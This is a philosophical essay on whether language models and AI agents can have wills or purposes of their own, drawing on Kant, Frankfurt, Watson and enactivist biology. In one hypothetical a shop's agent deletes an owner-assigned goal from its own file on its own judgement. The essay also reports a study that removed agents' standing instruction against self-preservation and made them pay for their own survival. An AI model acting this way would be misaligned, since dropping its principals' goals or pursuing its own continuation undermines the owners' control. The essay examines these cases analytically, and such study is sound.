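output = f(prompt, weights, random numbers)

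If human speech has sufficient causes, a similar relation holds for people:

utterance = g(surroundings, state of the speaker)

The first item alone does not settle the result in either case. The second formula conflicts with the manuscript's claim that people who say all human behaviour has causes assume what they should be proving. That is a reasonable objection to anyone who merely asserts that all human behaviour has causes. But a failure to find causes is evidence that there are none only if the search would probably have found them, and nobody has records of a speaker's brain and past that are nearly detailed enough for such a search.

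Engineers do have such records for a model and can follow every calculation behind an answer. The manuscript draws on the philosopher Richard McDonough, who held that an "engineering story" about a machine's insides must always be enough to explain its output, and that no such story accounts for human intelligence.

The manuscript ends more cautiously, saying that a scientific explanation of ordinary speech may never turn up and may not fit present ideas of causation, but not that one is impossible. If an explanation may exist, "no identifiable stimulus" describes what people currently know about speech and cannot establish that humans and machines differ in kind.

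### An agent's tenth step

Agents look like a harder case for the manuscript because they wrote or fetched much of the text they respond to. It argues that agents merely extend a model's productivity. It cites a catalogue of eighteen agent designs and observes that the agent serves identifiable human goals in all of them, even one where it anticipates what the user will want. In the manuscript's view, a delayed action is still a response to the input. The manuscript treats the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same way, because people register and direct them and a heartbeat prompts them to take part.

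Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why sales fell in March. The agent opens a spreadsheet, finds that returns of one kettle have doubled, and reads complaints about the lid. At its tenth step, it drafts a letter to ask the manufacturer whether the lids now come from a different supplier. The owner's prompt is one of the causes of that letter, but it did not mention kettles or lids, and a different spreadsheet would have led to a different result. Even with the same data, if each of the ten steps had three plausible versions, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences.

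A defender of the manuscript can correctly reply that the spreadsheet, the complaints and the agent's notes are also stimuli, but an observer could pick out the lid as the important one only after seeing the letter. If "stimulus" means the first prompt, it does not determine the tenth step. If it means everything the agent has taken in, the remark about the cousin's flat also had stimuli, such as the friend's complaint about the rent and a phone call from the cousin the week before. Chomsky rejected this broad use of the word when Skinner applied it to people.

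A person's upbringing is a cause of what they later say in much the same way. Without it they would have neither the language nor the opinions, but it does not determine what they will say on a given day.

The better argument for the manuscript's view is that the agent is still carrying out the shop owner's instruction at step ten. Adults do not generally spend their days carrying out their parents' instructions, and some do the opposite. But this argument concerns whose goals the agent serves. An employee's remarks in a meeting may be as hard to predict as anyone's, even though the manager called the meeting.

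### Random and continuous input

Starting an agent from something random could loosen its tie to its surroundings. According to the manuscript's discussion of this option, action for its own sake proves nothing. The agent would also have to act appropriately, and people would have to judge its actions appropriate without treating the machine as an extension of themselves.

Randomness alone is not enough, but an agent can begin with something random and continue sensibly. For example, a program could draw the word "heron" from a dictionary and give it to an agent that is helping to plan a retirement party and is free to ignore the word. The agent might then propose holding the party by the lake where the retiring colleague goes birdwatching. Nothing earlier in the conversation determined that proposal, and it suits the occasion. The word "heron" was an identifiable stimulus, but a person's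 idea can also start from one, such as a real heron seen from the bus.

Continuous input would remove the other obvious contrast, that a model runs only when prompted. The manuscript mentions only in a note that an agent may passively receive data, for example through a camera, and that a movement may then trigger an action. Some companion robots for older people already work roughly like this. An agent with a camera, a microphone and months of notes would almost always have input. So does a person, since the body keeps sending signals to the brain even in a dark and silent room.

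The longer such a stream of input runs, the harder it is to match a remark to its stimulus, and an observer without the agent's logs might find no match at all. The agent's speech would then count as stimulus-free merely because it was hard to trace, which can't be what Descartes or Chomsky had in mind. But if the agent's speech doesn't count because its logs would reveal the causes, then human speech counts only if a complete record of the person wouldn't reveal its causes, and nobody knows whether it would.

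The manuscript counts anything that reaches an AI system as a stimulus, so no set-up could make the system's output free of stimuli, even one that used a random word or a camera. This makes the difference between human speech and machine output one of kind, but only because of how the manuscript applies the word "stimulus" to machines. If it applied the word to people in the same way, human speech probably wouldn't be free of stimuli either.

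### Language models as scientific models of speech

In July 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on an article about language models and linguistics by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald. In one, Chandra Sripada and two colleagues at the University of Michigan argue that language models are the first workable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use. They reject the view that this ability must remain a mystery. People have built systems that speak fluently and suit their words to the situation, they say, and researchers can examine how those systems do it.

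Sripada and colleagues point to four mechanisms. A model represents meaning with a very large number of internal features, so it can register fine differences between situations. Attention gives more weight to the parts of the text that matter most at each point. Producing one token at a time allows the model to build sentences nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning, which is training on feedback, steers the model towards answers that suit the purpose. Earlier dialogue programs lacked this richness and worked only in narrow areas. In their commentary, Sripada and colleagues acknowledge that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests, and that the most impressive ones learn from text on the scale of the internet.

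These mechanisms explain why speech is unbounded and appropriate better than they explain why it might be stimulus-free, but they still weaken the argument that the ability is a mystery. Carchidi describes creative speech as neither determined nor random and yet appropriate, and quotes the philosopher John Collins, who wrote that it is as if the speaker had "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way. This is close to a literal description of sampling in a language model, so a physical process can combine chance, causes and appropriateness. It doesn't show whether human brains do anything similar.

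Futrell and Mahowald (2026) share this optimism in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries. They suggest that linguists neglected the question of how people know what to say partly because it was too hard for the methods they had. Many models now take in images as well as text, so researchers can study how a system chooses words to suit an image. They allow that a simple next-word predictor may have no goals or intentions of its own, but they think an agent may well need goals to do its work.

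Linguists closer to Chomsky remain unconvinced. In another of the commentaries, *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call language models useless for linguistics. They object that models calculate probabilities from vast amounts of text, whereas human language depends on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Their objection concerns grammar, so it does not answer the claim about how speakers choose what to say.

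Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn hierarchy from strings of words. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the main "is" to the front. A rule that moved the first "is" would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In a 2018 experiment, an older type of neural network learned a question rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later kept the same training data but made the training task more realistic, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

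Carchidi and the 2026 manuscript give the fullest answers from Chomsky's side about the choice of what to say, though neither addresses the commentary. Carchidi argued in 2024 that language models neither identify nor explain the creative aspect of human language use. The manuscript's account of functional appropriateness implies that the four mechanisms only show how a system finds fitting words once something has set it going. This objection has some force, but Chomsky's school has no rival explanation. By Carchidi's own account, the school's theory describes what makes creative speech possible but does not explain the speech itself. The four mechanisms could explain how someone finds the right moment and words to mention a cousin's empty flat, but not why that person cares whether a friend can pay the rent.

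## The view that a will must commit itself to its own ends

On one demanding view, an agent has a will of its own only if it endorses its goals, either because it judges them right or because it wants to be motivated by them. Someone who cares whether a friend can pay the rent, for example, does more than pursue a goal about rent. List's conditions do not require an agent to endorse its goals.

### Kant's two uses of spontaneity

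Immanuel Kant used "spontaneity" for two things that a mind must do for itself. The first is part of knowing anything. *Critique of Pure Reason* contrasts people's receptivity for impressions with the spontaneity of concepts, by which they think about what the senses supply. A person who picks up a stone gets an impression of grey and a feeling of pressure, but neither shows that both belong to one thing. In the passages that *From Kant's Critique* collects, Kant calls combining impressions "an act of spontaneity" because the senses can never supply the combination. Whoever combines them must also be able to attach the thought "I think" to each one, or the impressions would be nothing to that person.

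Kant distinguished such combining from mere association. Someone may notice that they feel pressure whenever they hold up a stone, which is a fact about their own experience. If they say that the stone is heavy, they claim that the weight belongs to the stone, whatever state they are in. A language model learns which words go together, but this may involve more than association, because predicting a text about two stones may require keeping track of which one is heavy. The model would still have to meet the condition about "I think", which requires a single self that could claim the model's internal states as its own.

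Kant also applies the idea of spontaneity to the will. He holds that a free will can act on a law it gives itself through reason, and not only on whatever inclination it happens to have. Someone who returns a lost wallet in the hope of a reward follows an inclination, while someone who returns it on the principle that nobody should keep other people's property follows a rule they apply to themselves.

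In *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that inclinations alone can't make a will free. He was answering philosophers who called an action free if its causes lay inside the agent, much as a clock is said to move freely because nobody pushes its hands. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge". An inclination follows from an earlier state of the person, which follows from a still earlier one, and nobody can control the past. This is true whether the causes are thoughts or gears. A will with only this kind of freedom would be no freer than a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once it has been wound up.

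An AI agent on a half-hourly timer is much like a turnspit. By this argument, removing the human message makes the agent no freer, because freedom doesn't depend on starting by itself. But the comparison also fits people. Kant accepted that everything people do, viewed as a series of events in time, follows from earlier events. He held that a thief could still have refrained from stealing, because the same person also exists outside time, as a "thing in itself", and gives itself the moral law there. In support, he argued that a wrongdoer may blame bad habits but can't silence his conscience.

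Nobody can observe a thing in itself, so this doctrine gives us no way to tell a free person from an unfree machine. If people can be free even though their behaviour has sufficient causes, then a complete causal account of a program's behaviour would not rule out that the program is free.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained how a motive can be a person's own without appealing to anything outside time. His 1971 article, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it.

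When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. It is what endorsement means here. He illustrates it with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

| Addict | Which desire he wants to win | Frankfurt's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to abstain, which always loses | The craving moves him against his will |
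| Wanton | Neither, because he does not care | He lacks free will, since he has no preference about what his will should be |
| Willing | The craving, which he would revive if it faded | He takes the drug of his own free will, although his will is not free |

The last verdict sounds contradictory. Frankfurt defines free will as the freedom to have the will one wants, and the willing addict lacks this freedom because he would crave the drug even if he wanted not to. Scanlon calls the match between his craving and his preference a coincidence. But the addict acts on a desire that he wants to act on, so Frankfurt holds that he may be responsible for taking the drug.

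Frankfurt allowed that a wanton could reason well about how to get what it wants while ignoring whether its desires are worth having. He counted all very young children and all non-human animals as wantons. The description also fits an AI agent that plans skilfully for whatever goals its file contains.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, took a stricter view. He said that an insect dodging a hand adjusts its movements intelligently but decides nothing. To decide, in his view, is to make up one's mind, and only a being that can step back from its own motives can do that. If he was right, a wanton has no will at all, free or otherwise, in the sense of a capacity to settle on an end.

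### What gives the higher desire its authority

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in 1975. A second-order volition is just another desire, so Watson asked why it should represent what the person as a whole wants. An addict might want the desire to abstain to determine what they do, yet not care whether this second-order desire has any effect. Adding a third-order desire would raise the same question about that desire, and so on without end.

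Frankfurt anticipated this in 1971, writing that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through every higher level and leaves no further question open. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on their work need not ask whether they want to want to want this. Watson replied that a higher desire then has authority only because the person identifies with it through this decisive commitment, so the desire's level cannot explain the identification.

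Watson starts from what people value. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She gives the drowning no value at all, rather than some value that other considerations outweigh. On this account, people act freely when their actions come from their values, which are roughly the ends and principles they would defend in a calm moment without deceiving themselves. They can reject any one value, but only by relying on others. Nobody can step back from all their values at once and still have a point of view, so the regress stops.

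Frankfurt later gave a different answer. According to Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Frankfurt's "The Faintest Passion" first presented identification as satisfaction, which means roughly that the person has no inclination to change the desire. In the 2005 lectures, the ideal is to be wholehearted, which means that the desire that moves a person is the one they want to be moved by, and no higher-level desire opposes it. This stops the regress because an absence of conflict is not another desire that needs approval. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that both answers stop the regress, but finds identification too strong a criterion for being a person and satisfaction too weak.

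Satisfaction looks too weak a test of commitment for machines, because an absence of conflict is evidence of commitment only in something that could have objected. A pocket calculator has no inclination to change anything about itself, but that doesn't make it committed to arithmetic.

Frankfurt's idea of caring gives an observer more to look for. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to take steps to revive the desire if it fades. A person can willingly flick a crumb off the table without caring about it in this sense, because they would not mind losing the wish to do it. People do not choose everything they care about. Parents can't stop loving a child by deciding to, and Frankfurt thought that such love, more than reason, gives people their final ends. He therefore did not require people to invent their ends, so an AI agent could meet his condition much more easily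 than Kant's.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet applies the idea of owning one's actions to language models. In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that have meaning for the agent itself, and an ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
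4. Language models have no such thoughts and no such ability.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for their output.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver expresses a commitment, even if it is a bad one. A promise illustrates the second premise, because someone who means to keep one knows what they have promised and can later recognise whether they kept it. The third premise is the view of free will that places Keshet close to the compatibilists.

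The fourth premise is the contentious one. The point that sampling is not choosing can't establish it alone, so the premise also depends on whether a model's words mean anything to it and whether it can take responsibility for what it says.

### Borrowed meaning

On meaning, Keshet draws on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A system trained only on text has learned how words relate to other words, like someone trying to learn a foreign language from a dictionary written only in that language. Any link between the words and the world seems to come from people. Keshet attributes that link to the users who interpret the output, while *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes it to the people who wrote the training text and calls a model's apparent grasp of meaning an inheritance from them.

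In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise describe Harnad's question as one about acquiring meaning instead of inheriting it, and they think models can acquire some. They argue that training sometimes selects internal states because those states track the world. If developers reward a model for true answers about rivers, an internal state that tracks which rivers flow through Vienna will survive training because it matches the geography, and not only because it predicts the next word. Tracking rivers becomes that state's function, whether or not a user is reading.

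Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, replies that the problem remains unsolved, because saying that an internal state carries information about cats connects it to a description of cats, when the task was to connect it to the animals. This is a serious difficulty, but it seems to apply equally to a description of a brain state. If so, it is a reason to doubt theories of meaning in general, rather than to think that people have meanings of their own while models have only borrowed ones.

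Keshet also argues that models that take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text and often report things that are not there. These failures are a matter of degree, and better training could reduce them.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects the grounding problem. He traces it to the theory that the mind is a computer, and argues that it arises for ordinary language only if we assume a questionable theory of meaning. He favours the view that words have meaning through their use under shared rules. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* objects that people use a model within such practices, but the model does not take part in them. To take part, it would have to give reasons, make commitments and answer for them.

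That objection still leaves open the question of commitment. A chess piece also has a role under shared rules, but nobody thinks it is playing the game. Even if a model's words have meaning, the model may not be committed to them.

### Responding to reasons

Many compatibilists count an agent as free if it responds to reasons, and Keshet denies that language models do. Porter (2024) argues in *Moral Agency in Silico* that they do. Porter gave models moral dilemmas, then added new facts, personal relationships or social pressure and prompted them to reconsider. Porter set the temperature to zero so that random sampling could not explain any changes in their answers. The models revised their judgements in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their own answers. Porter concludes that they have a limited, functional form of free will without consciousness.

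The experiment shows that a fixed mechanism can produce sensible revisions. It is weaker evidence that the model responds to reasons, because Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the judgements had stayed the same. A model that gives way to social pressure also changes its judgement, but pressure is often a poor reason. A better test would pair each good reason with an equally forceful bad one and check whether the model changes its judgement only for the good one. Porter also describes models as feeling discomfort at their own inconsistencies, but a changed answer cannot show that they feel it.

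Keshet's counterexample is a model that generates the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later generates a justification for breaking one, without reconciling the two or treating either as binding. This fairly describes a chatbot that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes between conversations can find both statements and withdraw one, so part of the difference between people and AI systems depends on how the systems are designed.

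Gubelmann rejects the grounding problem but agrees with Keshet that language models are not agents. In a separate argument based on Kant, also from 2024, he reasons that speaking is acting, that acting requires intentions, and that models have none. When a police officer writes down the wrong number plate, we can ask whether the officer misread it or did it on purpose. On his account, a chatbot that gave a hunter useless advice about deer would have an intention only if it made sense to ask whether it had malfunctioned or had misled the hunter to protect the deer. The wish to protect deer would also have to be the chatbot's own, not another rule its developers had added.

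He grants that models find their own means to a goal, and denies only that they set goals. He says this is because they are built mechanisms, whereas even a single cell maintains itself. But he leaves open that later systems might set their own goals.

### An agent that deletes one of its goals

Suppose a garden centre gives an AI agent a file with three goals: to answer customers correctly, to keep refunds low, and to mention the loyalty card. The agent is allowed to edit the file. After two months it deletes the goal about refunds. It writes in its notes that this goal had led it to stall customers whose plants arrived dead, and that it does not want to treat them that way.

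The agent might have made up its stated reason afterwards. The garden centre could check by rerunning the two months without the complaints about dead plants. If the agent still deletes the line, the complaints were not the reason. If the stated reason passes this check, then in Porter's view the agent has done what a free agent does, since it noticed a conflict with its values and revised its aims.

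Frankfurt would need evidence about which goal the agent wants to be moved by. The owner could get some by putting the deleted line back. A wanton agent would go back to discouraging refunds as skilfully as before, simply because the line was in its file. An agent with a second-order volition would treat the restored goal as unwelcome, perhaps by objecting each time it had to follow it. If it also cared about customers, it would renew that concern after the old notes had dropped out of its memory. However, a developer may train agents to accept corrections quietly, and an observer could then learn little from an agent's silence.

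Watson would ask whether the deletion came from something the agent values. If it did, the agent should defend fair treatment of customers in separate sessions and under different wordings, even when nobody has just complained. A view that changed with the tone of the question would look more like a passing urge than a value.

A Kantian would want the agent to act on a principle that it thinks binds every seller, even when doing so serves none of its other goals. If the agent dropped the refund goal because angry customers buy less, it was only choosing a better means. But deleting the goal on principle would still be an event with earlier causes, like everything the thief does, so it could not prove the freedom Kant had in mind.

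For Keshet, the agent would have to do more than make the edit and write the notes. It would also have to recognise the deletion as its own act, treat its stated reason as binding later on, and understand that reason for itself. Its behaviour could show the first two. Keshet offers no test for the third, and his argument from the way models generate text would apply to any further notes the agent wrote. The example therefore neither refutes nor supports his position.

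Applying Gubelmann's distinction between malfunction and intention means deciding whether the agent deleted the goal because of a fault, because somebody else had instructed it to, or for neither reason. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that agents which store and revise goals fall short of full autonomy, because their behaviour ultimately rests on a prompt that a person wrote. The garden centre agent's prompt allowed it to edit the file but did not specify which goal to drop. The stronger form of the objection is that the agent's concern for customers came from its training.

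### Training and upbringing

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the kinds of answers its developers want. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* objects that the model does not understand the reward as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. This describes the training algorithm well, which changes the weights regardless of how the model would respond to the change. But parents also praise a two-year-old for sharing long before the child can judge whether sharing is right.

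Frankfurt thought that the origin of a motive did not matter, and argued that people become responsible by taking responsibility for what they find in themselves. Aristotle, by contrast, held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. If Frankfurt was right, trained values are no worse a starting point than inherited or taught ones.

Watson objects with the example of *Brave New World*, a novel in which the state conditions its citizens to like the lives it has planned for them. They might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires, yet they do not seem free. Watson admits that his own theory has the same difficulty, though it can at least distinguish a value from a habit of feeling. Someone raised to feel an aversion to divorce may see no reason to stay married, and the aversion is then not one of their values. But this test would not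 detect conditioning that also shaped the person's considered judgements.

The difficulty is greater for AI, because a developer can train a model directly on statements that it endorses its values, which makes such statements weak evidence of endorsement. Few parents have that much control, and no parent can restore an earlier copy of a child and try again. Children also meet other adults, read books their parents dislike, and keep learning from their own experience, while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed.

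None of this makes training different in principle from an upbringing. A strict sect may try to stop its children from ever questioning it, while a developer could train a model to examine its values and let its conclusions affect later training. The important question seems to be whether the process leaves the agent able to reconsider what it was taught, which depends on how people design it. Requiring an agent to originate all of its values would rule out the model, but probably every human too.

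Even if trained values can become an agent's own, developers do not escape blame. Frankfurt considered a case in which one person deliberately makes another an addict, and held that both might be fully responsible for the addict's drug-taking. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, either of which alone would have turned on the light. Keshet would leave all the responsibility with people and institutions. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that this covers every case, because if a chatbot is treated as somebody's representative, nobody may be responsible for some of its statements. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or people must widen their idea of responsibility to include them.

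## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

Kant and Frankfurt asked what an agent must do to make its ends its own. Some biologists and philosophers first ask how anything comes to have ends at all, and they answer that purposes come from staying alive. An organism must keep rebuilding itself to continue existing, so some things are good for it and others bad, regardless of what anyone else thinks. A program's existence doesn't depend on what it does, so they conclude that its only goals are the ones people give it.

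On this view, a will requires purposes of one's own, and only something that maintains itself can have them. Being alive is not enough for a will, since a bacterium needs sugar but doesn't decide anything.

### How self-maintenance could give rise to goals

A rock lasts because it is hard and reacts with very little. Potter and Mitchell (2022) explain in *Naturalising Agent Causation* that an organism lasts only by working constantly. It takes in energy and keeps replacing its own atoms, so its pattern persists even though its matter changes.

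The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis". *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how it works in a cell. The cell's chemistry makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell controls that composition by moving substances through its membrane, which is made of the same proteins and fats. Each process depends on the others, and if one fails for long enough, they all stop. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it can't make the wick it needs.

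Self-production alone does not explain why an organism would treat one situation as worse than another while it is still alive. In the 2005 paper *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added a property he called adaptivity. An adaptive organism regulates itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive. For example, it may start looking for food when its reserves are low, well before it starves.

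Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned these ideas into three conditions that an agent must meet:

- **Individuality:** the system's own activity produces it and separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates what it does by standards that come from its own conditions of survival.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and is not merely pushed around by them.

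The third condition excludes some events that are good for an organism. If a nurse turns an unconscious patient over to prevent bedsores, the patient benefits but has not acted.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that the kind of organisation they describe "is not restricted to living organisms". Standards can also arise above the level of metabolism. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person is also a network of habits, which continue because the person keeps acting on them. For example, someone practises the violin because she thinks of herself as a violinist, and the practice keeps her one. This account helps explain why people have so many goals that do nothing for their survival, and it means that biological life may not be essential to the argument.

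### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity did not produce it and does not affect it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the network and the hardware, which is the same whichever program it runs.

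The model fails the normativity condition because people chose the error measure used in training, and nothing happens to the model if an answer is wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its own mistakes when asked, but never does so unprompted. This evidence is weaker now that reasoning models often correct themselves partway through an answer. Still, finding mistakes doesn't show that a model has anything at stake, since a spellchecker finds them too and has nothing at stake.

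Barandiaran and Almendros think AI models partly meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets the model going, and its output then "rolls down" a fixed path, though with some randomness. But when the model runs as part of an agent, it changes the path it is following. Self-prompting therefore makes an AI system more of a source of its own behaviour, but doesn't give it standards of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that models lack standards of their own, because a model can't tell whether it has succeeded without an outside signal.

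Jaeger goes further, calling the whole field of AI "algorithmic mimicry" and arguing that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else. In his view, making a model bigger would not give it agency, because agency depends on how a system is organised. In the later paper *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger and colleagues say that an organism becomes autonomous because the process that keeps it going is driven from within.

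Jaeger accepts that researchers have long known how to simulate self-production on a computer, but he denies that the simulation would be alive. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, and the chip stays the same whatever the program does. A cell has no such separation, because its genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only in the conditions that the whole cell maintains.

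This difference is real, but it is less clear why it should affect whether a system has purposes of its own. Self-maintenance was supposed to matter because it gives a system something to lose. A machine that could cease to exist by acting badly would have something to lose, even if its software could also run on another machine. Jaeger needs a further argument that purposes require the cell's particular mixture of code and chemistry.

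He also expects that AI will not reach general intelligence, partly because he counts setting one's own goals as part of it. The argument about purposes doesn't depend on that prediction, because a system could be extremely capable while all of its goals came from people.

### Mitchell on life and the open future

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, builds his account of free will on the same foundation. Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023) summarizes his book *Free Agents* as arguing that humans have free will because all organisms have agency. Potter and Mitchell treat agency as doing what one wants. On this view, free will also requires some ability to "want what you want", a position close to Frankfurt's. In a conversation published by The Transmitter (2025), Mitchell said of language models, "They can't die. They don't have any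 goals."

An excerpt from *Free Agents* by Mitchell (2023) adds that a system can't learn what causes what by watching. It has to intervene and see what changes, so general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency". Mitchell allows that software acting in a simulated environment might do this. An AI agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and reads the error message already intervenes in this way, although somebody else may have wanted the program repaired.

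In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) also argue, as a separate claim about physics, that the present state of the world does not fix a single future at any scale. In quantum physics, a particle can't have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, so there is no complete, exact state from which one future could follow. For larger objects, they point out that an exact physical quantity would generally need infinitely many digits. They argue that a finite object cannot contain infinite information, so beyond some decimal place there is no fact about what the next digit is.

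That would hardly matter if small differences stayed small, but in chaotic systems they grow. Suppose an imprecision of ε doubles at every step. After n steps it is:

ε × 2ⁿ

If ε is 10⁻³⁰, it grows to about 1 after 100 steps, because 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. Potter and colleagues cite simulations of three black holes whose paths depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they describe as the smallest possible division of space. They regard the brain as chaotic too. If so, its future would always be open, and no single quantum event would have to settle a decision.

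They conclude that philosophers should ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from, because many things could happen next and an organism has to bring about the one it wants. On their account, this openness also makes control possible, because the laws governing the smallest parts do not determine everything and the organisation of the whole can determine some of the rest.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* argues, against a companion paper by Potter and Mitchell, that an open future does not make agents more responsible. Potter and Mitchell themselves say that control appears only where something constrains the indeterminism. This is a good objection to the idea that chance adds to control, but it doesn't refute the claim that control requires physics to leave some outcomes undetermined. Whether physics does so is disputed, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics,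 such as many-worlds, are deterministic.

The claims about life and indeterminism are independent. A storm is chaotic, so its future may be open, but it has no purposes. Sugar would still be good for a hungry bacterium if the universe turned out to be deterministic. Indeterminism also does not separate people from machines, since a program can draw on a physical source of randomness, so any difference in kind between them would have to come from the claim about life.

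### A bacterium, a thermostat and an agent that pays its own way

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is the standard example of a simple agent. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a moment ago, and its metabolic state affects how it responds. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium uses it to rebuild the parts that detect sugar and swim towards it.

A thermostat also responds to a difference, in this case between the room's temperature and a setting. But a factory made the thermostat, and its owner can change the target from 20°C to 5°C. A cold room is bad for the people in it but does the thermostat no harm.

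An AI agent that must pay for its own computing is a harder case. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. Every call to a language model reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. The agents had no assigned task, but they could write, publish, make contacts and try to sell things. They could also rewrite the files describing who they were and how they should act.

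Each agent began with $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 79 an agent called sami published a collection of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5, equal to eight hours' allowance. Masumori and colleagues observe that a language model is much better at solving a problem somebody gives it than at finding the problems it must solve to survive.

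| Condition | Bacterium | Thermostat | Agent that pays for its computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met: it makes its own parts and boundary | Not met: a factory made it | Met only for its notes and self-description: others make and maintain the model and hardware |
| Normativity | Met: sugar helps to keep it in existence | Not met: the owner chooses the target | Doubtful: it stops without money, but only because people made that rule |
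| Interactional asymmetry | Met: it directs its own movement | Barely met: it switches the heating, but only as its setting dictates | Largely met: it starts activities and can change how often it wakes |

The doubt about normativity has two sources. One is that the agents' interest in surviving came partly from the researchers, whereas a bacterium needs no instructions to try to survive. An OpenClaw agent's standard instructions were to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed this text and told the agents that they were artificial life.

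The other is that "death" was an accounting entry. When the money ran out, the researchers changed the rule. They could also have left the agents switched off for a year and then restarted them from their files. Being restartable does not by itself disqualify the agents, since people can freeze and revive bacteria too. But a bacterium at normal temperatures falls apart unless it acts, while files on a disk can sit unchanged. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents produce themselves.

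Other developers have built the same rule into software that anyone can copy. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless described Conway's Automaton, a template for agents that must earn enough to keep running. A tighter budget or a better business plan would make such an agent more independent of its owner, but the agent would still depend on a rule that its owner could cancel.

### Companies

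Companies act on goals although they have no metabolism. If French is right that a company is an agent in its own right, something that is not an organism can have purposes. But a defender of the argument from life can agree with Velasquez that the purposes belong to the company's members, who are all alive.

The example of a firm is a bigger problem for that defender than it first appears, because a firm does maintain itself in a way. It replaces staff who leave, much as a cell replaces its atoms, and it must bring in money or close. It could therefore come close to meeting the conditions in *Defining Agency*, which do not require biological life. The reply is a fair challenge to the claim that purposes require a metabolism of one's own, but not to the claim that they require self-maintenance. If the reply is only that goals help explain what firms do, it applies List's test, which is a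 different standard.

### Drives that came from evolution

Another reply is that human drives also came from outside. People didn't choose to feel hunger or to love their children. Potter and Mitchell write that natural selection "infuses organisms with the purpose to persist", and that a chemical means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors. If a goal can be an organism's own despite that history, then giving an AI system a goal through training doesn't by itself prevent the goal from being the system's own.

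Defenders could point out that developers have aims and evolution does not, but a maker's aims do not seem decisive. A couple may have a baby partly so that its cells can save a sick sibling, and the child still has purposes of its own. The better defence is that a cell has purposes of its own because its survival depends on what it does now, wherever its drives came from. A cell assembled by chance a minute ago would have no evolutionary history, but it would still need sugar.

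So the reply answers Jaeger's complaint that people impose an algorithm's goals from outside, but not the argument about present dependence. Evolution raises a different difficulty for that argument. Pacific salmon swim upriver to breed and then die. Breeding is surely one of the salmon's own goals, but it doesn't keep the salmon alive. Jaeger says that most such cases make sense as benefits to offspring or relatives. But that explanation appeals to the history of the species, not to what the individual needs to survive. Self-maintenance may therefore explain how purposes began without being the source of every purpose an organism has.

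### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines that regulate their own internal condition, as a body regulates its temperature. Such regulation is called homeostasis. In a simple version, a robot has a drive equal to the distance between its present battery charge, x, and a target, x*:

drive = |x − x*|

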